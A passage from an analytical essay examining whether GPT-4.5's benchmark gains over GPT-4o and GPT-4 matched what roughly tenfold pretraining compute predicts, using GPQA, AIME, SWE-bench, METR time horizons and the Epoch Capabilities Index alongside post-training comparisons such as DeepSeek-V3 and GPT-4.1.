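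The hardest objection to all of these comparisons came from a commenter on tmychow's post, who wrote that post-training has become "more effective and also potentially more focused on the evals of interest", meaning the benchmarks that people watch. Without access to the models from before post-training, outsiders can't tell how much of a gain came from scale.

The DeepSeek-V3 model shows how much post-training can do. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025, changing only the post-training. Epoch AI tested both versions.

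| | December 2024 | March 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 57% | 68% | 11 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 65% | 76% | 11 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 16% | 38% | 22 points |
| Average length of a GPQA answer | 611 tokens | 1,163 tokens | |

DeepSeek raised its model's GPQA score in three months, with no new pretraining, by almost as many points as Denain's trend predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. The updated model nearly tied with GPT-4.5, although its pretraining took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's compute. Its answers were almost twice as long as before, so some of the gain probably came from writing out more steps.

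OpenAI could have improved GPT-4.5 in the same way, but its launch post is inconsistent about this. In the appendix, OpenAI attributes the benchmark gains to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", its term for pretraining, while in the opening paragraph it credits larger-scale pretraining and post-training for GPT-4.5. OpenAI also says that new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones made GPT-4.5 easier to steer and more natural in conversation. It doesn't mention any effect on science or mathematics, but if the smaller models included o1 or o3-mini, training on their worked solutions could have helped GPT-4.5 on exams as well.

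There is some reason to think the effect on GPQA was modest. OpenAI described GPT-4.5's post-training as similar to GPT-4o's, apart from the new supervision techniques. Straightforward memorization during pretraining is unlikely, because GPT-4.5's training data stopped in October 2023, a month before GPQA was first posted. Post-training data can be more recent, so the October cutoff doesn't rule out targeted training.

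If post-training contributed, say, 5 of the 20 points by which GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, the other 15 would still be in the middle of the expected range. The gain from scale would look weak only if post-training contributed 10 points or more and GPT-4o's compute was near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

### Why the mathematics scores are weaker evidence

In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, about four times GPT-4o's 9.3%. This gain is larger than the one on GPQA, and the model's defenders could reasonably cite it. But it is hard to say how much of it the extra compute should have produced.

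Denain's trend covers MATH Level 5 rather than the AIME, and on that test compute explains much less than it does on GPQA. The scores of models with similar compute were often far apart:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
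| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 45% |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 36 points higher than Llama 3 70B with practically the same compute. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would require more than 100 times as much compute. GPT-4 used more compute than either model but had the lowest score in the table. GPT-4o scored 47% or 48%, more than double GPT-4's score, with probably about the same compute, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini did equally well. Contamination may explain some of the variation. MATH has been public since 2021, and Epoch AI warns that many developers have fine-tuned their models on mathematical text that may overlap with it.

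Near the middle of the scale, a slope of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute is about 0.7 units of ℓ. If AIME scores rise with compute at that same rate in ℓ, a very rough forecast for GPT-4.5 is between 14% and 22%, starting from GPT-4o's 9.3%. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, well above that range.

However, 36.7% is 11 of the 30 problems in that year's two papers. With so few questions, the standard error on a single attempt is about 9 points, so the top of the forecast is within two standard errors of the result. The DeepSeek update also shows that AIME scores can jump for reasons unrelated to pretraining. It gained 22 points on Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a set of 45 problems that students wrote in the style of the real exam, compared with GPT-4.5's 27-point gain on the real one. Zhang and colleagues' finding that hard mathematics depends heavily on post-training supports the same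 conclusion.

The AIME result is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4.5 barely improved on GPT-4o. However, a few months of better post-training could have produced most of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence that it came from ten times the compute.

### Why o3-mini's higher scores don't settle the question

Critics at launch often pointed out that o3-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, beat GPT-4.5 on both exams, including by 87.3% to 36.7% on the AIME. These results mattered to anyone choosing a model, but they don't show that GPT-4.5 fell short of its compute trend.

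The trend relates scores to pretraining compute among models that mostly answer without long reasoning. OpenAI improved its reasoning models mainly through post-training, and also used far more computation for each of their answers. Denain left o1 out of the trend for lack of a compute estimate, but it wouldn't have fitted anyway. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than GPT-4o. The trend predicts a gain of about 1 point on GPQA from that increase, but o1 scored about 28 points higher than GPT-4o.

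Longer answers account for part of that. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI found that turning it on made answers 10 to 20 times as long. Measured in equivalent compute, it attributed about half of the total improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to the extra thinking. On GPQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% without extended thinking and up to 80% with it. GPT-4.5 has no extended thinking, so its 69% should be compared with the 66%.

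A fair comparison of GPT-4.5's and o3-mini's pretraining would give both models the same reasoning training and thinking time. OpenAI said it expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but it never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so outsiders could not check.

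## Coding and agent tasks: SWE-bench, Aider and METR's time horizon

Fixing a bug in a large program takes more steps than answering an exam question, because the model has to read unfamiliar files, change some of them, run tests and try again. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on three coding benchmarks by 7 to 22 points. Nobody has published a compute trend for any of the three, so the estimates of expected gains are rougher than for GPQA.

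### The three coding tests

Princeton researchers introduced SWE-bench in October 2023 with 2,294 problems from the public issue lists of twelve Python projects. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) explains that a system has to find the relevant files, write a fix and pass hidden tests. Some of the problems were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct fixes, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on the 477 of these that it had validated on its own infrastructure, and gave the model one attempt at each.

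SWE-Lancer Diamond consists of real freelance jobs that paid $500,800 in total. The model writes code in about half of them, and in the others it acts as a manager and picks the best of several proposals for solving a problem.

Aider polyglot is a benchmark by Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant Aider. It has 225 short, self-contained exercises in six programming languages. Willison relayed Gauthier's scores on launch day, and the other figures below come from OpenAI.

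| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o | Gain in ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 7 points | 0.32 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 9 points | 0.47 |
| Aider polyglot | 23.1% | 45% | 60.4% | 22 points | 1.00 |
| GPQA, for comparison | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 18 points | 0.97 |

The last column uses the conversion ℓ, which makes gains from different starting scores easier to compare. GPT-4.5 improved about as much on Aider's exercises as it did in science, but only a third as much on SWE-bench. One unit of ℓ may take more compute on one test than on another, but this difference is large. With 477 problems, the standard error on the SWE-bench gain is about 3 points, so the true gain could be as small as 1 or 2 points.

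On SWE-Lancer, GPT-4.5 earned $186,125, compared with $138,750 for GPT-4o and $89,625 for o3-mini. But $144,500 of that came from manager jobs, where it chose correctly 44% of the time. It solved 20% of the jobs that required writing code. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 also did slightly better than o1 on this test, so reasoning models didn't lead on every coding test.

### What to expect on SWE-bench

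Two sizes of the same model give a rough idea of how much SWE-bench scores rise with scale. Alibaba released Lingma SWE-GPT with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters and tested both versions with the same software around them. *UTBoost* (2025) lists leaderboard scores on SWE-bench Verified of 18.2% for the small version and 28.8% for the large one. That is a gain of 0.6 units of ℓ for ten times the parameters, or about ten times the compute if both trained on the same amount of text.

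GPT-4.5 probably used between 5 and 26 times as much compute as GPT-4o. At the Lingma rate, that should have raised the score from GPT-4o's 30.7% to between 41% and 51%. GPT-4.5 scored 38%, only about one standard error below the low end of that range. This weakly suggests underperformance, since the comparison covers only two models.

The test has problems, but they probably don't explain the shortfall. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems and solutions have been getting into training data. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 share an October 2023 cutoff, and larger models memorize more, so contamination should have favored GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also had plenty of room to improve, since the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) was 97% by September 2026.

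A likelier explanation is that the test depends on much besides pretraining. A language model only produces text, so to fix a bug it needs a program around it that shows it files, runs its commands and returns the output. GPT-4o's score changes a good deal with that program:

- 23.2% with SWE-agent, an early program from the Princeton group
- 29.8% in Princeton's later runs
- 30.7% in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-4.5
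- 33.2% with a program called Agentless, when OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified

These runs may not all have used the same version of GPT-4o, but the 10-point spread is wider than GPT-4.5's lead. OpenAI marked its launch scores as "best internal performance" and didn't describe the setup behind each one. Developers also had nine months to build agent programs suited to GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 was new.

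Post-training matters too, because it teaches a model how to behave as an agent. Without teaching a model any new facts, a developer can train it to stop repeating actions that don't work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found this kind of repetition in 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1.

OpenAI's system card gives a more direct example from a set of agent tasks, such as setting up a server that runs another language model. GPT-4.5 scored 25% on these tasks before OpenAI applied its safety mitigations and 40% afterwards. On SWE-bench Verified, the same two versions scored 35% and 38%. Both versions probably came from the same pretraining run, in which case changes made after pretraining raised the score on the first set of tasks by 15 percentage points.

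### The claim of a tenfold gain

In one online debate about scaling, a commenter defending GPT-4.5 argued that it scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, and offered this as solid evidence that extra pretraining was still improving models as much as before.

The ratio is correct if the comparison is with the lowest score that any version of GPT-4 got. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 1.7% on the original SWE-bench with retrieval and about 12.5% with SWE-agent. With retrieval, a search tool picks out files that look relevant and pastes them into the prompt. The model then writes its fix in one go and can't open other files or run the code. SWE-agent gives the model commands for browsing, editing and testing code over multiple steps.

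The retrieval score comes from an early version of GPT-4, while the SWE-agent score comes from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which *SWE-agent* (2024) used. On the cleaner Verified set, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.8% with retrieval and 22.4% with SWE-agent. GPT-4.5 scored 38.0%, almost 14 times GPT-4 Turbo's score with retrieval and 1.7 times its score with SWE-agent.

Even 1.7 is too generous to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's setup in 2025 was better than SWE-agent. GPT-4o has scores from both setups, so it can link the two models:

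| Model and program | SWE-bench Verified | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval | 2.8% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | 22.4% | 8.0 times |
| GPT-4o with SWE-agent | 23.2% | 1.04 times |
| GPT-4o in OpenAI's setup | 30.7% | 1.32 times |
| GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's setup | 38.0% | 1.24 times |

The two changes to the program around the model multiply the score by 10.6, which accounts for the entire tenfold gain, and the two changes of model multiply it by 1.28. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* also attributes the early jump on SWE-bench to the surrounding program rather than to larger models.

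This split isn't exact. A better model may get more out of a good agent program than a worse one would, and nobody has published a score for GPT-4.5 with plain retrieval. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 problems, and if GPT-4.5 had failed all of them, its score would drop to about 36%. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 might also have done worse than GPT-4 Turbo. None of this could account for the difference between 1.28 and ten. SWE-bench now also has a leaderboard where every model runs in the same minimal program, because the main one compares whole systems.

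Ratios are also misleading when the starting score is close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8% is 14 problems out of 500. If it had solved four more by luck, GPT-4.5's score would have been less than 11 times as high, instead of almost 14. The same result looks modest when measured by the failure rate, which fell by about a third, from 97% to 62%.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose that fixing a bug takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will fix 2.8% of the bugs, and one that gets each step right 91% of the time will fix 39%. The improvement in reliability is useful, but smaller than most people would imagine if they heard that a model had become fourteen times better.

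### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs. Kwa and colleagues, who developed the measure at METR, used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from one-second choices to projects of many hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, gave each model about eight tries at each one, and fitted this curve:

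$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, h is the model's time horizon, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

According to OpenAI's system card, METR had seven days before GPT-4.5's release to test an earlier, unfinished checkpoint, and it saw some of OpenAI's internal results. METR ran quick experiments with an agent program it had tuned for o1. It estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. Using an unfinished checkpoint and an agent program tuned for a different model could both have lowered the result.

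METR had figures for the older models from the same method, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later revised them:

| Model | Original estimate in minutes (95% interval) | Revised estimate in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) |
| GPT-4.5, early checkpoint | about 30 | |
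| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |

On the original figures, GPT-4.5's horizon was 5.6 times GPT-4's and 3.3 times GPT-4o's. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is typically about a fifth of the horizon for 50%. If success falls with task length at that rate, GPT-4o would complete about 27% of 30-minute tasks, compared with 50% for GPT-4.5. This is a gain of about one unit of ℓ, similar to the gains on Aider and GPQA, so the small SWE-bench gain looks more like an exception.

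The revised figures are lower for the older models mainly because METR added, removed and corrected tasks. For GPT-4o, a change of testing software also contributed. METR published no revised figure for GPT-4.5. It might have been lower than the original, as GPT-4o's was, or about the same, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was. Dividing GPT-4.5's original 30 minutes by GPT-4's revised 3.5 minutes would give an almost ninefold increase, but the two figures are based on different sets of tasks.

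METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone can often move a model's time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The ratio between two models' horizons is more reliable than either horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts both in the same direction.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5's compute should have produced a 30-minute horizon, because no accepted trend links time horizon to pretraining compute alone. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to release dates and found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days. This trend predicts a horizon of 24 minutes by GPT-4.5's release if it starts from GPT-4o, and 59 minutes if it starts from GPT-4. But progress over time reflects better methods and training aimed at agent work, as well as compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the trend, describes apparent stagnation after GPT-4 until developers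 scaled up reinforcement learning, and calls the connection with effective compute unclear.

OpenAI's earlier models allow a crude estimate. The horizon rose 162-fold, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, while training compute rose about 10,000-fold. The horizon therefore grew 3.6 times for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should reach 19 minutes, and one with 5 to 26 times GPT-4o's compute should reach between 23 and 56 minutes. GPT-4.5's 30 minutes is above the first forecast and within the second. These forecasts are, if anything, too high, because the slope also includes four years of better methods. But the slope is based on only two models, and GPT-2 could barely do any of the tasks.

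### Whether compute was the cheapest way to get there

Together, the coding results are compatible with the usual improvement from about ten times the compute, though the SWE-bench result is on the low side. OpenAI could still have been unhappy with them, because a model can improve as much as its compute predicts and still not be worth its cost.

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he thought OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be a weaker coder than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a nickname for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model than GPT-4.5. He is an outsider, but the scores make his impression believable. That version of Claude solved 38.0% of the problems on Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, exactly GPT-4.5's score in OpenAI's own tests. Princeton's setup doesn't seem to have produced unusually high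 scores, since GPT-4o got 29.8% there, about a point less than OpenAI reported. Anthropic, using its own agent program, had reported 49% for the same Claude model.

The running costs differed more than the scores. Princeton paid $67 to run the benchmark on Claude and $80 to run it on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, so its run would have cost $1,200 to $2,400 if it had used the same number of tokens as GPT-4o. The cost per solved problem was about 35 cents for Claude and would have been $6 to $13 for GPT-4.5.

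Other developers had also found ways to train a good coding model with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 48% on Aider polyglot, slightly more than GPT-4.5, with less than a fiftieth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI's own o3-mini reached 61% on SWE-bench Verified mainly through post-training. Transformer describes reasoning training in this period as offering comparable gains "for a tiny fraction of the cost".

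These results show that by February 2025, a company that wanted a model to code better had little reason to pursue that through ten times as much pretraining. Like o3-mini's exam scores, they don't show that GPT-4.5 fell short of its compute trend.

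## A composite measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark works well for comparing GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. A test that GPT-3.5 could partly pass leaves GPT-4 little room to improve, and a test hard enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-4.5 is often so hard that GPT-3.5 can only guess. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4.5 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-4 and 8 points higher than GPT-4o. Judging by Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute should add between 4.5 and 8 points, so the gain over GPT-4o looks on trend or slightly better. But GPT-4.1, a far cheaper model that OpenAI released less than seven weeks later, has nearly the same score.

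### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which testing specialists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

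The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08). A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML.

If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took one exam, and GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 took a harder one, GPT-4 would link the two exams because its capability is the same in both. One shared model isn't enough, because a 30-point gap in scores can mean a small difference in capability on a test where scores rise steeply with capability, or a large difference on a test where they rise slowly. Estimating these slopes takes many models with overlapping results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and fitted every capability, difficulty and slope together.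 Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model, adjusts multiple-choice results so that guessing counts as zero, and uses the best result for a model with several settings.

The fit doesn't use training compute or release dates, so comparing an index score with a compute estimate is fair as long as the estimate didn't come from benchmark scores.

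The units are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted test results unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends the scale to be linear, so that a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. That depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one and on a single number being enough to describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't fully describe a model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse.

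In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, written with Emilia Álvarez, Barry (2026) says this provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI trims it to 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on how the scores are trimmed. If the trimming only stretched or shrank the whole scale, the ratio between two gains would stay the same.

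### The scores

These scores are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, before the switch, so the current values may differ somewhat.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 113.0 | 105.1–117.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | 116.0–124.2 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
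| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 137.5 | 134.7–139.0 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |

Earlier refits of the index barely changed the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. In an older Epoch AI table, which covers models up to December 2025, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2. The interval for GPT-4 was then twice as wide as it is now, running from 114.6 to 132.7.

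On a benchmark whose difficulty is halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, an 11-point gain means that GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-4.5 about 77% if scores rise with capability as steeply as they do on ARC-AGI. If they rise as gradually as on WeirdML, the scores should be 39% and 61%.

METR's time horizons are a rough check on the size of the gain. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-4.5's horizon should be 4.9 times GPT-4's and 3.2 times GPT-4o's. METR's original estimates gave 5.6 and 3.3. Numbers this uncertain wouldn't usually agree so closely, and the check isn't fully independent because METR's results are among the 59 benchmarks.

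### The step before GPT-4.5

The index rises 13 points from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the original GPT-4, and 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If both steps took about ten times the compute, the second gained slightly less than the first, which would be mildly disappointing but well short of a collapse in returns.

Unfortunately, the result depends on which versions of the models one picks.

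| Versions compared | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), older table | 7.2 | 11.4 |

The step to GPT-4.5 is the smaller of the two only in the first row. Much of the uncertainty in that comparison comes from GPT-4's score, because an error in it makes one step larger and the other smaller. If the March 2023 model's true score is 123, which is well inside its interval, the steps in the first row become 10 and 15 points.

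Oddly, the newer of two GPT-4 versions released three months apart scores 4 points lower. The two scores probably aren't based on the same set of tests. Epoch AI couldn't run GPQA on the March version, so that version's score may depend more on results OpenAI reported itself, and Epoch AI warns that developers can pick the results that make a model look good.

The steps also took different amounts of time. GPT-4 came out a year after the original GPT-3.5, while GPT-4.5 took almost two years more, and better methods contributed to both gains. (The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is stranger still as a starting point, since it came out *after* the original GPT-4.)

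The last row allows a rough correction for efficiency growth. If efficiency grew fourfold a year and GPT-3.5's compute was halfway between GPT-3's and GPT-4's on a log scale, effective compute rose about 34-fold in the first step and 150-fold in the second. The gains are then 4.7 and 5.2 points per tenfold rise in effective compute, which is about the same rate.

Neither rate is precise, but the older table also allows a direct test of the half-generation argument. It puts InstructGPT 175B, OpenAI's instruction-trained version of GPT-3, at 104.6, so the full step to GPT-4 was 21 points. Measured in orders of magnitude, GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in compute was 54% of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That predicts a gain of 11.5 points, and GPT-4.5 gained 11.4. The match is mostly luck, because InstructGPT's interval runs from 80 to 112, which puts the predicted gain anywhere from 8 to 25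 points.

### What compute bought the Llama models

Comparing models within one developer's family avoids most of the problems caused by differences in release dates and training methods. For example, Meta released the three Llama 3.1 models on the same day in July 2024.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval | Points per tenfold compute since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
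| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 | 4.5 |

The 70B compute figure comes from the 6ND formula, using the 15 trillion tokens implied by the 8B figure. Epoch AI's higher estimate of 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would raise the last slope to 5.1.

From the smallest model to the largest, the index rises about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Extending a straight line through all three models to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times GPT-4's compute, gives a forecast of 135.9 for GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6. The forecast ranges from 134 to 139 across the hardware estimates. GPT-4.5 was also on or above the trend in tmychow's Llama 3 test.

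The slope near the top of the compute range matters more because GPT-4.5 lies beyond that range. Extrapolating from the 405B model at 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute gives an expected score of 132.3, which GPT-4.5 exceeds by 5 points. But the only evidence for the slowdown is a 3.5-point gap between two models whose 90% intervals partly overlap.

Ho and colleagues calculated slopes for three Llama generations on their own scale. In index points, the slopes are about 10 per tenfold increase in training compute for the first LLaMA, 11 for Llama 2 and 7 for Llama 3.1. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure because it is so much lower than the others, though they found no good reason to exclude it. Llama 3.1 is closer to GPT-4.5 in scale than the older families are, so its lower slope could also be a real sign of diminishing returns.

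| Baseline | What the comparison counts | Observed gain | Expected at 8 points per tenfold | Expected at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Ten times the raw compute | 8.3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Ten times the raw compute | 11.4 | 8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 150 times the effective compute | 11.4 | 17.4 | 9.8 |

The GPT-4o row is the most useful, because better methods had less time to add to the gain. GPT-4o's compute is uncertain, but if GPT-4.5 used between 5 and 26 times as much, the steeper slope predicts a gain of 6 to 11 points. GPT-4.5's actual gain is in the middle of that range. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute, Llama 2's slope predicts a gain of 11 points, somewhat more than GPT-4.5 achieved.

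The last row shows GPT-4.5's worst result in the index. At 8 points per tenfold increase, two years of better methods plus ten times the compute should have added 17 points, but the model gained 11. Starting from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 instead would close most of that gap, and using the lower slope would close all of it.

### Progress over time

Epoch AI also fits a line to the models that had the best score when they came out, leaving out reasoning models. This line rises about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and reaches 135.6 on the day of GPT-4.5's release. GPT-4.5 is 2 points above the line, within the 90% prediction interval of 130.3 to 140.4.

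GPT-4.5 is the last of the ten models in that fit, so it pulls the end of the line toward its own score. Refitting without it lowers the slope to 5.8 points a year and the forecast to 134.9. GPT-4.5 is then 2.7 points above the line, or about half a year ahead.

The original GPT-4 influences the fitted line even more, since it is almost a year older than the next model. Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points in February 2024, and progress sped up after that. A line fitted to just the eight models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 rises more than 10 points a year and forecasts a score of 137.2 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored about what the pace of the year before its release predicted.

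Keeping up with the trend over time doesn't show that GPT-4.5 kept up with the trend in compute. The trend over time reflects larger training runs, better data and better post-training, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 two months before GPT-4.5, with less than a fiftieth of the compute. A developer that uses ten times the compute might reasonably hope to score well above a trend that others are following with much less.

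Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute. They estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year on their scale, or 7 index points, with a range of roughly 2 to 12. Over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the central estimate comes to 14 points, which is more than the whole observed gain even before counting any extra compute. But this rate doesn't apply to GPT-4.5, because every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and OpenAI deliberately left reasoning out of GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models was already at 143.8 when GPT-4.5 came out.

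### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, 46 days after GPT-4.5. Like GPT-4.5, it is not a reasoning model, although Epoch AI's trend analysis, for simplicity, counts every model after GPT-4.5 as one. The two models' scores differ by 0.1 points, and in the older table GPT-4.1 was ahead by 0.2. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, scored 135.8.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, parameter count or training data. GPT-4.1 costs much less to run than GPT-4.5, which suggests that it is a much smaller model, but it was not necessarily trained with much less compute.

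If GPT-4.1 used about as much compute as GPT-4o, better methods would account for its 8-point lead over GPT-4o's November 2024 version. At the steeper Llama slope, that lead is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o first came out 11 months before GPT-4.1, so efficiency would have improved about tenfold in a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are six- to ninefold a year, with a very wide range, so this rate is fast but believable.

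Some of those methods may have come from the GPT-4.5 research program, as some of GPT-4o's did. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4.1 on GPT-4.5's answers, a common way to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one. There is no public evidence that it did, but if so, part of GPT-4.1's score comes from the compute used to train GPT-4.5.

Two models with equal scores can also have different strengths. GPT-4.5's clearest gain was in recalling rare facts, which few of the 59 benchmarks test. SimpleQA Verified does, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, so Epoch AI may never have run the model on it. Well over half of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding, puzzles or agent work, where post-training helps most.

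How much extra compute contributed to GPT-4.5's 8-point lead over GPT-4o depends on how many of GPT-4.1's improvements GPT-4.5 already had. GPT-4.5's pretraining probably ended in September 2024, too early to use newer pretraining methods, which suggests that extra compute explains most of the lead. But its post-training continued into early 2025. If OpenAI had already developed most of GPT-4.1's post-training by then and used it on GPT-4.5, the extra compute contributed less than the Llama slopes suggest.

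## Why users and critics saw a small step

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in OpenAI's launch post, yet many people who tried it in February 2025 saw little difference. Fortune (2025) took the launch as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep its lead. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, called the model "mostly a nothing burger" the day it was released. *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz's collection of early reactions, also quotes two AI forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who pushed back their estimates of when much more powerful AI would arrive. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, was puzzled by the disappointment, because earlier tenfold increases in compute had each added about 10 points on GPQA, and GPT-4.5 scored nearly 20 points higher than GPT-4o.

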